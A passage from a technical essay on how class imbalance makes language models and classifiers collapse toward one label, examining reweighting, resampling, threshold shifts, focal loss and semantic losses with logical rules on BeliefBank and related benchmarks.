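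Mistral's probabilities changed even more than its answers. The average probability it gave to "supports" for false claims fell from 0.785 to 0.011, which De Lima and colleagues interpret as a strong shift against accepting false claims. Yet the final model accepted 42% of them. If the probabilities of its two answers had added up to one, "supports" would have had a probability of at least 0.5 for each accepted claim, and the average would have been at least 0.21. Most of the probability must therefore have gone to other outputs, as it did when Macaw was asked to name the largest animal without a list of options.

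One of the researchers' experiments came close to varying the label ratio directly. Their dataset contains each claim in its original wording and in up to five other styles, such as emotional or sensationalist. While training Llama 3.1 8B on 15,000 examples, they cut the weight of some false claims to 0.3. In some runs these were the false claims written in one style, and in a control run they were the same number of false claims chosen at random.

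With all examples at full weight, the model gave "supports" an average probability of 0.532 for false claims. Reducing the weight of emotional claims lowered this to 0.508, and reducing the weight of random ones raised it to 0.641. If about a sixth of the false claims lost weight each time, the change in class ratio should have added only about 0.03. Which examples lost weight therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as the ratio.

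### Fact-checking with uneven labels

Fact-checking datasets are often imbalanced. In AVeriTeC, a collection of claims for testing fact-checking systems, nearly 60% of the training labels are "refuted". *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) reports that models gave this answer too often, and that several never used the rare label for conflicting evidence on any test claim, though they still used other labels.

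One result in the same paper is closer to Macaw's. Llama 3.1 70B labelled more than 85% of the climate-change claims in ClimateFEVER as refuted. Fewer than 20% of them are, so the model wrongly rejected at least 65% of all the claims. This comparison didn't vary the ratio of labels in the datasets, so it can't show that uneven labels caused the error. Qwen2.5 14B rejected most claims before any further fine-tuning, so a model's starting bias could produce a similar result.

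Very small training sets can also lead a model to give every input the same label. *An Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Transformer Framework for Health Misinformation Verification* (Bukar, Abduljalil and colleagues, 2026) reports on three small language models trained on 42 health claims labelled true, false or misleading, and tested on 14 others. BERT labelled ten correctly. RoBERTa labelled seven correctly, and its precision and F1 are exactly what it would get by giving all 14 claims the same label.

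DeBERTa labelled six claims correctly at first. After the researchers gave the rarer classes more weight and added paraphrased examples, it put every test claim in one class and got five right. RoBERTa chose a class that fits seven of the claims, so DeBERTa must have chosen another, and the correction may have made it favour that label. The researchers did not test the original ratio against a balanced set of independent claims, and with 42 training examples, the effect of imbalance can't be separated from the effect of having so little data.

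### Detectors of hallucinations and wrong steps

A hallucination is a statement by a language model that the facts or its source documents do not support. Huang and Lane (2026), in *SHAM-Bench*, compared models that detect hallucinations and found that fine-tuned detectors tend to flag them in new data at the rate at which they occurred in the training data.

One detector, PsiloQA, was trained on responses of which 96% contained a hallucination, and it flagged nearly every response in the tests. Its F1 was 0.547 on summaries in which 47% of the words were hallucinated, but only 0.072 on answers in which 4% of the words were. The RAGTruth detector was trained on mostly accurate text and had the opposite problem. It scored 0.835 on summaries like those in its training data and 0.357 on the ones with many hallucinations.

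Huang and Lane did not manipulate these rates, and the two detectors also differ in size, training method and data. The PsiloQA detector nearly collapsed, while the RAGTruth detector only flagged too little. The F1 scores seem to be averaged over responses, with a perfect score for each accurate response left unflagged. This favours a detector that flags little when most of the test responses are accurate, so the RAGTruth detector's high score on familiar data may partly reflect how rarely it flags anything.

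*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar bias in a detector that scores individual tokens. Hallucinated tokens were rare in the detector's training data, which biased it towards low scores.

Researchers also train models to judge each step of a solution to a maths problem. These are called process reward models. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, point out that 73% of the steps in PRM800K, a common training set, are correct, although only 14% of the full solutions are. A single wrong step makes a solution incorrect, but most of its other steps can still be right. They compared five models:

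| Model | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95% | 31% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 96% | 21% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 58% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52% | 74% |

Agrawal and colleagues attribute models' tendency to accept wrong steps to imbalanced labels and cross-entropy training. None of the models collapsed to giving one answer almost every time, and GenPRM-7B has the opposite bias.

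Another result suggests that the ratio is only part of the cause. The researchers continued training Qwen-PRM-7B with the ordinary loss on data built from pairs of one correct and one wrong step. Half the steps in these pairs are wrong, but the share of wrong steps the model accepted fell only from 69% to 67%. This isn't a clean test of balancing, because many of the "wrong" steps were later steps from the same solution, which may be correct but come too early.

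### Too many "I don't know" answers

Developers often train models to decline questions they can't answer, and a model can learn to decline too often. *FinRAG-12B* (2026) varied the share of unanswerable examples from 10% to 30% when training a model to answer banking questions from documents. With too few, the model gave unsupported answers, and with too many, it declined questions that the documents could answer. The best balance was 22%. Changing the ratio shifted the model's behaviour, but the paper reports no collapse. Unanswerable examples were always a minority, so a model can decline too often even when most of its training examples have an answer.

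The effect can also spread between topics. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) reports that even a small number of refusals to time-related questions affected how often a model declined other kinds of questions. Adding one answerable contrast example for every refusal limited the spread as the number of refusals grew.

*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) gives an explanation that doesn't depend on the class ratio. The researchers checked which questions a model tended to get wrong, replaced those answers with "I don't know" and trained the model on the result. The model then declined many questions it could answer. The paper attributes this to questions that look similar to the model but have opposite labels, and to the model learning answers during training to questions still labelled "I don't know". The first cause could also affect BeliefBank, whose questions are similarly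 worded.

Models trained to abstain on some prompts don't always abstain on others, however. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half the training prompts told the model to answer "I don't know" when a question was unanswerable. When the researchers left this instruction out of the test prompts, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero, because the model had learned to decline only when told to.

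### Skewed sets that did little harm

The original Flipkart reviews are an example of harmless imbalance. The model that Krishna and colleagues trained on them was 93% accurate on other Flipkart reviews, well above the 81% it would get by always answering "positive".

*RSHallu* (2026) tested the ratio more directly, in models that answer questions about satellite and aerial images. It kept the number of training examples fixed and varied the ratio of normal to misleading questions. A balanced set reduced hallucinations the most, but the differences were small.

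Keeping the imbalance may even help. *Fast and Faithful* (2026), which trains a hallucination detector, recommends simple losses over ones designed for imbalanced data. It also reports that the most useful training data had a hallucination rate similar to that in real use. The threat-report training data also had a class balance similar to its test set's, but the models still answered "low" almost every time. One possible reason is that a hallucination detector can compare a response with its source documents, which give stronger evidence of hallucination than a threat report gives of its grade.

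## Can reweighting, resampling or a new threshold fix it?

Reweighting, resampling or a new threshold can each make a model that answers "false" to everything start answering "true" again, though it will usually also answer "true" to more false facts. These remedies need only the labels, not logical rules. How much they help depends on whether the model can still tell true facts from false ones.

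### Giving true facts more weight

Reweighting multiplies the loss on every true fact by a number w:

−[w y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

With this loss, the best constant probability of "true" is

wπ / (wπ + 1 − π)

At π = 0.1 this comes to 0.25 for w = 3, 0.5 for w = 9 and 0.69 for w = 20. The usual choice is w = (1 − π)/π, which is 9 here and makes the two classes count equally.

The weight also cancels the early push towards "false". In the example with ten facts, the nine false ones initially push the shared bias down by 4.5. With the weight, the true one pushes it up by 4.5 instead of 0.5, so the bias doesn't change. The model gets all ten facts right after one step, compared with 34 without the weight.

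Calibration suffers, because a weight of w multiplies the odds that the model learns by w. Take the earlier model that gives 200 of 1,000 statements a probability of 0.36 and the other 800 a probability of 0.035. With w = 9 it would learn 0.84 and 0.25, and its answers would change as follows:

| | Unweighted | w = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 0 | 72 |
| False alarms | 0 | 128 |
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.84 |
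| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| F1 | 0 | 0.48 |

The model now labels most of the true facts correctly, but 64% of its "true" answers are wrong. If training has worked as intended, dividing the odds by w recovers the original probabilities.

The weight on true facts has to match the class ratio in the training set. Of the 796 T1 facts that led to Macaw's collapse, an estimated ten are true, so the weight should be about 79. A weight of 9, taken from the published ratio, would only raise the best constant probability of "true" from 0.013 to 0.10. But with a weight of 79 and 64 facts per update, about four updates in ten would contain no true fact, and in most of the others a single true fact would outweigh all the false ones combined.

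### How the weights wear off

Class weights can stop mattering if training runs long enough. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs with weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks called dogs. After 1,000 epochs, they had no clear effect. Byrd and Lipton also made one class rare and weighted the loss to compensate, but this did not balance the networks' answers.

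The explanation comes from linear models. Once a linear model labels every training example correctly, it can keep lowering its loss by making all its scores larger, which changes none of its answers. In the long run, the decision boundary ends up as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side, so its position depends on where the examples are, not on their weights.

The ten-fact model shows what this means for a new fact. To score +1 on the true fact and −1 on the false ones with a shared bias b, it needs a weight of 1 − b for the true fact and −1 − b for each false one. Long training leads to the solution with the smallest sum of squares:

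b² + (1 − b)² + 9(1 + b)²

The minimum is at b = −8/11, with or without class weights. As before, only the bias applies to a new fact, so the model answers "false".

*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) confirms the finding, reporting the same early effect on images, and also shows that weighting does correct imbalance in simple models. In both studies, L2 regularisation, a penalty on large network weights, preserved some of the effect, while dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions* (Cortes, Mohri and Zhong, 2025) addresses the same weakness by adding a separate margin for each class to the weighted loss. This did much better than plain weighting in their tests, all of which used images.

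For a short fine-tuning run, though, the finding is a weak objection to reweighting. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases, which usually takes three or four epochs, but with the more extreme weights its answers took over 100 epochs to settle. Macaw had three passes over the T1 facts and scored only 0.46 on them, so it was far from fitting them all, and weights would probably have had an effect. Calanzone and colleagues also used weight decay, a close relative of L2 regularisation, which might have helped to preserve that effect.

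### Repeating, dropping and writing facts

Researchers can also change the training set. At π = 0.1, the BeliefBank calibration set has about 107 true facts and 965 false ones. Repeating each true fact nine times balances the set and has the same average effect on the gradient as w = 9. Repetition spreads the true facts more evenly over the updates than weighting does, but its effect wears off in the long run for the same reason, since copies add no new examples near the boundary.

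Repeating examples can also lead a model to memorise them. Gao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Imbalanced Data Learning*, warn that a classifier can overfit to identical copies and learn rules that are too specific. The risk is clear with T1, because balancing it would mean showing Macaw each of about ten true facts some 240 times over three passes.

Dropping false facts avoids the copies but loses information. A balanced calibration set would keep 214 labelled facts and drop 858. Some of the dropped facts would probably teach the model little, since a model that already rejects "a poodle is a cat" gains little from the label on "a poodle is a horse". Others may be the false statements that the model tends to accept.

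There is better evidence that dropping facts changes a large network's answers. When Byrd and Lipton removed examples of one class, the predictions shifted towards the other class, and reweighting did not shift them back. They suggest removing examples as an alternative to weights when the training set is large. Mor and Carmon's formula gives a rough idea of the effect. In the earlier example with 100 true and 900 false training facts, dropping 800 false ones would cut the error on new true facts from 17% to 1.7%, but raise the error on new false facts from almost nothing to 1.7%. On a test set of 1,000 facts with π = 0.1, that would mean about 15 more hits and 15 more false alarms.

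The threat-report experiment by Wang and colleagues supports the same conclusion for language models, because training on a balanced set less than a third as large kept the model from answering "low" to almost everything. T1 is too small for this, as a balanced version would have only about 20 facts. For larger sets, a compromise is to keep three false facts for each true one and weight the true ones by 3, which also makes the best constant probability 0.5.

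Many resampling methods create new examples of the rare class by averaging existing ones. This makes little sense for written facts, since no statement lies halfway between "a poodle has a tail" and "a pine has needles". Yousefimehr, Ghatee and colleagues (2026), in *Data Balancing Strategies*, analysed 116 studies of resampling and related methods and found that the best choice depended on the data, the classifier and the score.

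Writing new true facts takes more work, but it is the only kind of resampling that adds information about the rare class. The new facts should resemble those in the test. Macaw's good results after training on random samples suggest this, since those samples included true T2 facts.

False facts can be negated to make true ones, so "a poodle is a cat" becomes "a poodle is not a cat". Adding the negation of every fact to the set gives equal numbers of true and false statements. But at π = 0.1, a model could then be right 90% of the time by answering "true" to statements that contain the word "not" and "false" to all others. It would still answer "false" to every statement in the original set that lacks that word.

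Calanzone and colleagues added false statements to their ConceptNet training set. After training with the semantic loss, Llama 2's F1 on 432 narrower categories rose from 0.21 to 0.72, but they report no run without the added statements, so it is also unclear how much those statements helped.

### Moving the decision threshold

A skewed training set shifts a well-calibrated model's scores by the log of the prior odds, so subtracting that amount removes the shift. If z is the log-odds that the model gives to "true", the adjusted score is

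z′ = z − τ ln[π / (1 − π)]

where τ is a scaling factor, normally 1. At π = 0.1 the log of the prior odds is −2.20, so the adjustment adds 2.20 to every score. This is the same as answering "true" whenever the original probability is above 0.1. In a language model, it means adding 2.30 to the log-probability of "yes" and 0.11 to that of "no".

Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020) show in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* that this rule minimises the balanced error (one minus balanced accuracy) if the model's probabilities are correct. In the example with 200 statements at 0.36, it gives the same answers as training with w = 9, so F1 is again 0.48. The rule requires no retraining and leaves the original probabilities available.

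The adjustment can't change the order of the statements, because it adds the same amount to every score. If a model gives every statement a probability of 0.1, they all move to 0.5, and the true ones still can't be told from the false ones. The adjustment can help only if the model still ranks true facts above false ones. Calanzone and colleagues published Macaw's answers but not its probabilities, so it is unknown whether a new threshold would have fixed the T1 run.

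Overconfidence also shifts the cutoff. Suppose a network's log-odds are all twice what they should be. With τ = 1, it would accept only statements with a real probability above 0.25, when the cutoff should be 0.1. Setting τ = 2 corrects this. Menon and colleagues therefore recommend choosing τ on held-out data or calibrating the model first.

A trained model's lean towards "false" may also be stronger or weaker than expected from the label ratio. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) proposes measuring it by averaging the model's predicted probabilities over the data. If Macaw's average probability of "true" were 0.02, the amount to subtract would be −3.89 instead of −2.20. The method raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.7 points in twelve comparisons on two image sets.

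### A threshold for F1

The threshold that is best for balanced accuracy is usually too low for F1. F1 equals 2TP / (Y + T), where Y is the number of "true" answers and T the number of true facts. Answering "true" to one more statement, which has a probability p of being true, adds 2p to the top on average and 1 to the bottom. That raises F1 only if

p > F1 / 2

So the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the best F1 the model can reach. In the running example, the best F1 is 0.48, so the threshold is 0.24. A statement with a probability of 0.15 would pass the cutoff for balanced accuracy, but labelling it true would lower the expected F1.

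This rule assumes calibrated probabilities. It is safer to sort held-out facts by their probability, calculate F1 at every cutoff and keep the cutoff with the highest score. For BeliefBank, the held-out facts should come from entities outside the training set, because the test facts do too. With seven calibration entities, researchers could train on six, score the seventh and repeat this for each entity. They could then choose the threshold using all 107 or so true facts. A single held-out entity would supply only about 15, so each fact would change recall by nearly seven points.

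Label shift changes the right threshold. If the share of true facts in the test rose from 10% to 35%, with the same kinds of evidence, the best F1 in the example would be 0.73, and the threshold that achieves it on the model's original probabilities would fall from 0.24 to about 0.11. When the test share is known, developers can correct for the shift by replacing the training prior with the test prior, as *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) describes. But the survey *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (2021) points out that the test share usually isn't known.

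No single threshold suits a model trained on T1 for both T1 and T2 facts. On the earlier estimates, the model should multiply its odds by 42 for T2 facts, which means accepting anything with a probability above 0.023. For T1 facts, it should keep the usual cutoff of 0.5 to make the fewest errors. A threshold chosen on held-out T1 facts would therefore be far too strict for T2.

Even separate thresholds might not be enough, because true T1 and T2 facts probably differ in kind. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) notes that logit adjustment can also go wrong when a class has too few training examples to represent its test examples.

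### Adjusting the scores during training

Menon and colleagues also put the adjustment inside the loss. *BeeTLe* (2023), a paper on predicting which parts of a protein antibodies bind to, extends their method to yes/no labels. During training, the loss uses the probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(z + ln[π / (1 − π)]))

and afterwards the model answers from z alone. The prior is already in the formula, so the network doesn't have to learn it. At the start of the ten-fact example z is 0 and p is 0.1. The nine false facts push the bias down by 0.9 in total and the true one pushes it up by 0.9, so the early drift doesn't begin.

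This version loses its advantage with long training, as weights do. Mor and Carmon note that once a linear model can separate its training data, the adjusted loss eventually leads to the same boundary as ordinary cross-entropy. Adjusting the scores after training still works in their analysis, because no later update can undo it.

Combining remedies can overcorrect. A weight of 9 followed by an adjustment of 2.20 multiplies the odds by 81, so the model gives a statement with no evidence either way a 0.9 probability of being true. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) reports a milder case on a skewed set of images in 100 classes. Accuracy was 45.8% with balanced sampling, 47.2% with logit adjustment and 45.0% with both. The combination did best on the rarest classes, but accuracy on the most common ones dropped from above 62% to 49%.

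### Focal loss

Focal loss gives more weight to the examples that a model currently gets wrong:

−α (1 − q)^γ ln q

Here q is the probability that the model gives the correct label, γ controls how quickly easy examples lose weight, and α is an ordinary class weight. With γ = 2, a false fact that the model labels "false" with probability 0.9 keeps 1% of its loss, while a true fact that it labels "true" with probability 0.1 keeps 81%.

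A plain class weight is the same for every true fact, whereas this factor depends on how well the model does on each one. A false fact that the model wrongly accepts counts as much as a true fact that it wrongly rejects. This could help with Macaw, whose original problem was accepting plausible falsehoods.

Without the class weight, however, focal loss doesn't remove the imbalance. When every probability is 0.5, focal loss reduces every fact's weight by the same factor, so the false facts still outweigh the true ones by nine to one. At π = 0.1 and γ = 2, the best constant probability rises from 0.10 to about 0.31, which still means "false". Reaching 0.5 requires the same nine-to-one class weight as before. The probabilities are also no longer calibrated.

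Wu, Dwivedi and Leskovec (2025), in *Large Language Models are Good Relational Learners*, used focal loss to train a system in which a small Llama model answers yes/no questions about databases. In one task, predicting whether a user of a question-and-answer site would stay active, only 5% of the training labels were positive. They noticed that language models usually reached very high accuracy on such tasks but a low AUROC, which means they ranked positives above negatives poorly, and adopted focal loss to avoid this. A new threshold would not have been enough, because it doesn't change the ranking.

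Their finished system had an AUROC of 91% on that task, but only 67% on predicting ad clicks, where 4% of the labels were positive. The main experiments don't compare focal loss with cross-entropy, so we can't tell how much focal loss contributed. But the two tasks had similar class ratios, so the gap in AUROC suggests that the evidence in the data mattered more than the ratio.

In another case, focal loss was not enough. Li and Zhu (2026), in *Subjective Multi-Bias Detection with Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on top of Llama 2 to detect three kinds of biased wording in Wikipedia sentences. Their first versions did about as well as a BERT model, which had a macro-F1 of 0.33. They then tried focal loss and a related asymmetric loss, but the classifier still misclassified many examples of the rarer kinds.

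Training a separate yes/no classifier for each kind of bias did help, raising macro-F1 to 0.59. The most common kind no longer dominated the other two, but each classifier's data still contained far more unbiased sentences than biased ones. F1 was 0.75 for the most common kind and about 0.5 for the others. BeliefBank already consists of yes/no questions, so this solution has no direct equivalent there. Li and Zhu give no scores for the focal-loss runs, so it is hard to say how badly those runs failed.

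### The comparison missing from BeliefBank

Calanzone and colleagues compare the semantic loss only with unweighted cross-entropy. They did not test class weights, a rebalanced version of T1 or a different threshold. We therefore can't tell how much of the gap between an F1 of 0.96 and one of 0.03 a simpler correction would have closed.

A new threshold could help a lot or very little, depending on how well Macaw still ranked the facts after T1 training. A fair reweighting baseline would weight true facts by about 79 and train for as many updates as the semantic-loss model.

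### Which remedy to try first

It makes sense to start with the remedies that cost least and to let the model's probabilities decide what comes next.

1. Save the probability of "true" for every training fact and for facts about held-out entities, and calculate AUROC for both. If the held-out ranking is good, choose a new threshold on those facts and stop there.
2. If the ranking is poor even on the training facts, train again with a class weight or with the adjustment inside the loss, but not both. Calculate the correction from the set actually used for training, and check F1 on held-out facts every few updates.
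3. If the model ranks its training facts well but not the new ones, it has probably memorised them. Write more true facts of the kinds that the test contains, and drop some of the false ones if there are plenty.
4. Try focal loss, with a class weight, if the remaining errors are mostly false statements that the model finds plausible. Compare it with the same class weight alone, since the published results on language models don't show that the extra factor helps.

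## Can a semantic loss fix it?

A semantic loss trains a model on logical rules, and it can keep the model from answering "false" to everything if researchers tie the rules to facts they know to be true. Macaw's F1 reached 0.96 when it was trained with a semantic loss on T1 facts and such rules, compared with 0.03 when it was trained with cross-entropy on the T1 facts alone. Implications alone would not have been enough, because a model that answers "false" to everything satisfies all of them.

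### The probability that a rule holds

*A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) introduced the semantic loss. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model's answers satisfy a rule, if each answer is drawn independently using the model's probabilities.

Calanzone and colleagues illustrate it with the rule "if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal". Let p₁ be the probability that the model gives to "a daffodil is a flower" and p₂ the probability it gives to "a daffodil is mortal". There are four possible pairs of answers, and only one breaks the rule:

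| Flower? | Mortal? | Rule | Probability | Value when p₁ = p₂ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | holds | p₁p₂ | 0.01 |
| false | true | holds | (1 − p₁)p₂ | 0.09 |
| false | false | holds | (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) | 0.81 |
| true | false | broken | p₁(1 − p₂) | 0.09 |

The first three probabilities add up to 1 − p₁(1 − p₂), so the loss is

L = −ln[1 − p₁(1 − p₂)]

When both probabilities are 0.1, the rule holds with probability 0.91 and the loss is 0.094.

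Xu and colleagues derive this definition from a few requirements. Logically equivalent rules must have the same loss, so rewriting the rule as "if a daffodil is not mortal, it is not a flower" doesn't change the loss. For a single labelled statement, the loss must match cross-entropy. They prove that only one function, apart from a constant factor, meets all their requirements.

The semantic loss was intended as an extra term, added to an ordinary loss on labelled data. In one test with 100 labelled images of handwritten digits and many unlabelled ones, adding the rule that each image shows exactly one digit raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. The labelled images were balanced across the ten digits, so the test didn't measure how well the method works under class imbalance. Calanzone and colleagues use the semantic loss as their only loss, so any labels have to be encoded in the rules.

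### Compiling rules into circuits

A rule about K statements has 2^K possible combinations of answers, so directly adding up the probabilities of those that satisfy the rule soon becomes impractical as K grows. Calanzone and colleagues therefore use software that compiles each rule into a circuit, a network of additions and multiplications that gives the same total.

Take the rule that an albatross is an animal if it is a bird, and also if it breathes. Five of the eight combinations satisfy it. They fall into two groups: either "animal" is true and the other two statements can be anything, or all three are false. The probability is therefore

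p(animal) + [1 − p(animal)] × [1 − p(bird)] × [1 − p(breathes)]

The two groups can't overlap, so the circuit can add their probabilities. Within a group, each factor is about a different statement, so the circuit can multiply the factors. The computing time then grows in proportion to the size of the circuit. For BeliefBank, compiling a rule and computing its loss took 2.5 milliseconds.

The semantic loss uses the rules only during training. The fine-tuned Macaw answered the BeliefBank questions in 2,405 seconds, while ConCoRD, which runs a second model and a solver each time, took 3,669 seconds.

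### Why an implication allows the all-false answer

In the daffodil example, a model can bring the loss to zero by calling both statements false or both true, so which way the loss pushes the model depends on its initial predictions.

The slope of the loss with respect to p₁ is (1 − p₂)/[1 − p₁(1 − p₂)], and with respect to p₂ it is −p₁/[1 − p₁(1 − p₂)]. At p₁ = p₂ = 0.1 these are 0.99 and −0.11, so the push to lower the antecedent's probability is nine times the push to raise the consequent's. At p₁ = p₂ = 0.9 the magnitudes swap. The downward push is larger whenever p₁ + p₂ is below 1. If the two statements share a bias, as in the earlier example with ten facts, training on an implication pushes a model that is already biased towards "false" further towards it.

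Exclusion rules make this worse. "If a daffodil is a flower, it is not a fish" holds with probability 1 − p₁p₃, where p₃ is the probability of "a daffodil is a fish". Lowering either probability reduces the loss. A model that answers "false" to everything therefore satisfies every implication and exclusion, while one that answers "true" to everything violates the exclusions.

Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications*, compare this imbalance to class imbalance. Their example is the rule that all ravens are black. If a model labels an object as a raven but not as black, training can change either label. Most objects are neither black nor ravens, so removing the raven label is more likely to be right. Similarly, most category statements in BeliefBank are false, so lowering the model's confidence in a rule's antecedent will often be correct. But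 training also lowers its confidence in the few antecedents that are true.

*Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (He, Dai and Li, 2022) calls this tendency implication bias and shows it in a small experiment. Each example had a colour and a shape, and all the blue examples were circles and all the circles were blue. The network had shape labels and one rule linking "blue" and "circle". At first it predicted the colours correctly, but after training with the rule it no longer predicted blue for any example. In one version it also got shapes wrong, even though it had been trained on their labels.

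Most of the examples were neither blue nor circles. Each pushed the antecedent's probability down only slightly, but together they outweighed the examples the rule was about. He and colleagues measured how true an implication is with the formula 1 − x + xy, where x is the antecedent's probability and y the consequent's. This equals 1 − p₁(1 − p₂), so their explanation also applies to the semantic loss of a single implication.

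### Backward rules and entailment correction

The backward rules in BeliefBank were meant to discourage the all-false solution, but they would not do so in a semantic loss. "If X has a tail, X is a dog, or a cat, or …" holds if a model denies that X has a tail. Suppose, for simplicity, that only one category has the property. The forward and backward rules together then require the two statements to have the same label, which happens with probability

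p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

At p₁ = p₂ = 0.1 this is 0.82, and lowering either probability increases it. Adding the backward rule therefore makes the loss push the consequent's probability down instead of slightly up.

These rules worked better for Kassner and colleagues because their solver also penalised changes to Macaw's original answers. Macaw had labelled nearly all the true facts correctly, so rejecting all of them would have incurred a large penalty. The backward rules then allowed a well-supported property, such as having a tail, to count as evidence for one of the categories that could explain it.

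Calanzone and colleagues probably left out the backward rules. They count 2,224 general rules, the sum of the 1,836 forward implications and the 388 exclusion pairs. Mitchell and colleagues count 4,060 rules in the same dataset, exactly 1,836 more.

Backward rules also depend on a complete list of categories. If "lizard" is missing from the list of things with tails, the rule counts against a gecko having one. He and colleagues tested a similar idea from logic programming, Clark's completion, which turns a set of one-way rules into a two-way rule. Completion stopped helping as they removed rules, because the completed versions of the remaining rules were wrong.

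ConCoRD's entailment correction, which gives extra weight to rules whose two parts are both true, deals with the problem more directly. The earlier example had a belief with ten implied statements, two of them labelled false. If ConCoRD's second model is 90% sure of each implication, then without the correction, rejecting the belief scores 1 and keeping it scores 0.1² = 0.01, which favours rejecting it. With the correction, each rule that is satisfied because the belief is false scores at most √0.1. Rejecting the belief then scores at most 0.00001 across the ten rules, so the solver keeps it unless Macaw's own confidence strongly favours rejecting it.

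He and colleagues instead give less weight to examples whose loss on a rule is low, since most of these have an unlikely antecedent. One version ignores every example whose loss is below a cutoff. They tested it on images arranged as sums, with one labelled image per class. Accuracy was 86%, compared with 68% for the semantic loss and 19% for their own loss without the correction.

The benefit was much smaller with rules like "if it is a shark, it is a fish", which resemble BeliefBank's. With ten labelled images per class, accuracy was 45.2% without rules, 43.1% with the semantic loss and 45.6% with the best corrected version. The difference between using no rules and using the semantic loss is smaller than the variation between runs.

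A rule that requires exactly one option to be true, like the one Xu and colleagues used for digits, could exclude the all-false answer. Under that rule, calling every option false with certainty makes the loss infinite, whereas BeliefBank's exclusions only require that at most one option be true. But an "exactly one" rule helps little when the model can't tell the options apart. If the model gives ten categories the same probability, the loss is lowest when that probability is 0.1, so the model still answers "false" every time. The rule helps once the model rates one category above the others, because it then lowers the others' probabilities.

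### Fixing the antecedent as true

In their workshop paper, Calanzone and colleagues acknowledge that a bare implication can hinder factual accuracy, because it accepts a false antecedent as readily as a true one. Their solution is to add the antecedent's known label to the rule. For the daffodil, the rule becomes "a daffodil is a flower, and if it is a flower, it is mortal". Only one pair of answers satisfies this, true and true, so the loss is

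−ln(p₁p₂) = −ln p₁ − ln p₂

This loss is ordinary cross-entropy with both statements labelled true. At p₁ = p₂ = 0.1 it equals 4.6, about 49 times the loss for the implication alone.

If the antecedent is known to be false, as in "a daffodil is a fish", the two remaining pairs of answers differ only in the consequent. The loss is −ln(1 − p₁), which is cross-entropy on the antecedent alone, so the rule provides no training signal for the consequent.

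The next table compares the pushes on the model's scores, calculated as in the earlier example with ten facts, when both probabilities are 0.1.

| Rule | Loss | Push on the antecedent | Push on the consequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implication alone | 0.094 | 0.089 towards "false" | 0.010 towards "true" |
| Implication and backward rule | 0.198 | 0.088 towards "false" | 0.088 towards "false" |
| Implication, antecedent fixed as true | 4.6 | 0.9 towards "true" | 0.9 towards "true" |
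| Implication, antecedent fixed as false | 0.105 | 0.1 towards "false" | none |

With these fixed antecedents, the semantic loss changes the training data in two ways. It adds labels, because a true antecedent and a rule together determine the label of a consequent that may be missing from the training set. This is how Macaw could learn about T2 facts while training only on T1. The loss also reweights the existing labels, because it counts each antecedent once for every rule it appears in.

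The new labels are probably few. BeliefBank has about 18 rules per general concept, and T1 contains an estimated ten true facts. If those ten have an average number of rules, only about 180 of the 14,005 grounded constraints have a true antecedent. They would supply roughly 150 "true" labels for consequents, including repeats, and 30 "false" ones from exclusions. The other 13,800 or so would only add repeated "false" labels for their antecedents.

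On these estimates, between 2% and 3% of all the labels in the loss are "true", compared with about 1% in T1 itself. The semantic loss therefore barely reduced the overall skew, yet Macaw did very well. Most of the labels for consequents were now "true", though, and each training pass involved many more loss terms. Either change could have prevented the collapse, so the overall ratio can't be the only thing that matters.

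### Llama 2 with three sets of rules

Calanzone and colleagues also trained three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with the semantic loss. The first learned the negation rule, which requires opposite answers to a statement and its negation. The second learned implications with the antecedent's label fixed. The third learned both, with the negation rule applied to antecedents and consequents. Negation self-consistency is the share of statements for which the model's answers satisfy the negation rule.

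| Version of Llama 2 7B | F1 | Negation self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Cross-entropy on T1 and T2 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Negation rule alone | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| Implications with facts | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| All combined | 0.75 | 0.82 |

The model trained on implications scored much higher than the one trained with cross-entropy, even though the cross-entropy training set should already have contained nearly all the labels the rules could supply. New information therefore probably doesn't explain the gap. The rules also gave the labels different weights and produced about 13 times as many loss terms per pass, which may account for much of the gap.

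Its negation score of 0.01 means it almost always gave a statement and its negation the same answer. If it called "an albatross is a bird" true, it also called "an albatross is not a bird" true. Part of its F1 of 0.98 may therefore reflect a tendency to say "true".

The version trained on negation alone suggests how far such a tendency could go. On EntailmentBank, it answered "yes" to 2,538 of the 2,635 statements and never answered "no". With the same labels on BeliefBank, its F1 was 0.44. If it was again answering "yes" to everything, about 28% of the test facts were true, close to the 35% estimated for T2, the facts set aside for testing. Always answering "true" would then score 0.44, far below 0.98. An F1 of 0.98 also requires at least 96% of the "true" answers to be right.

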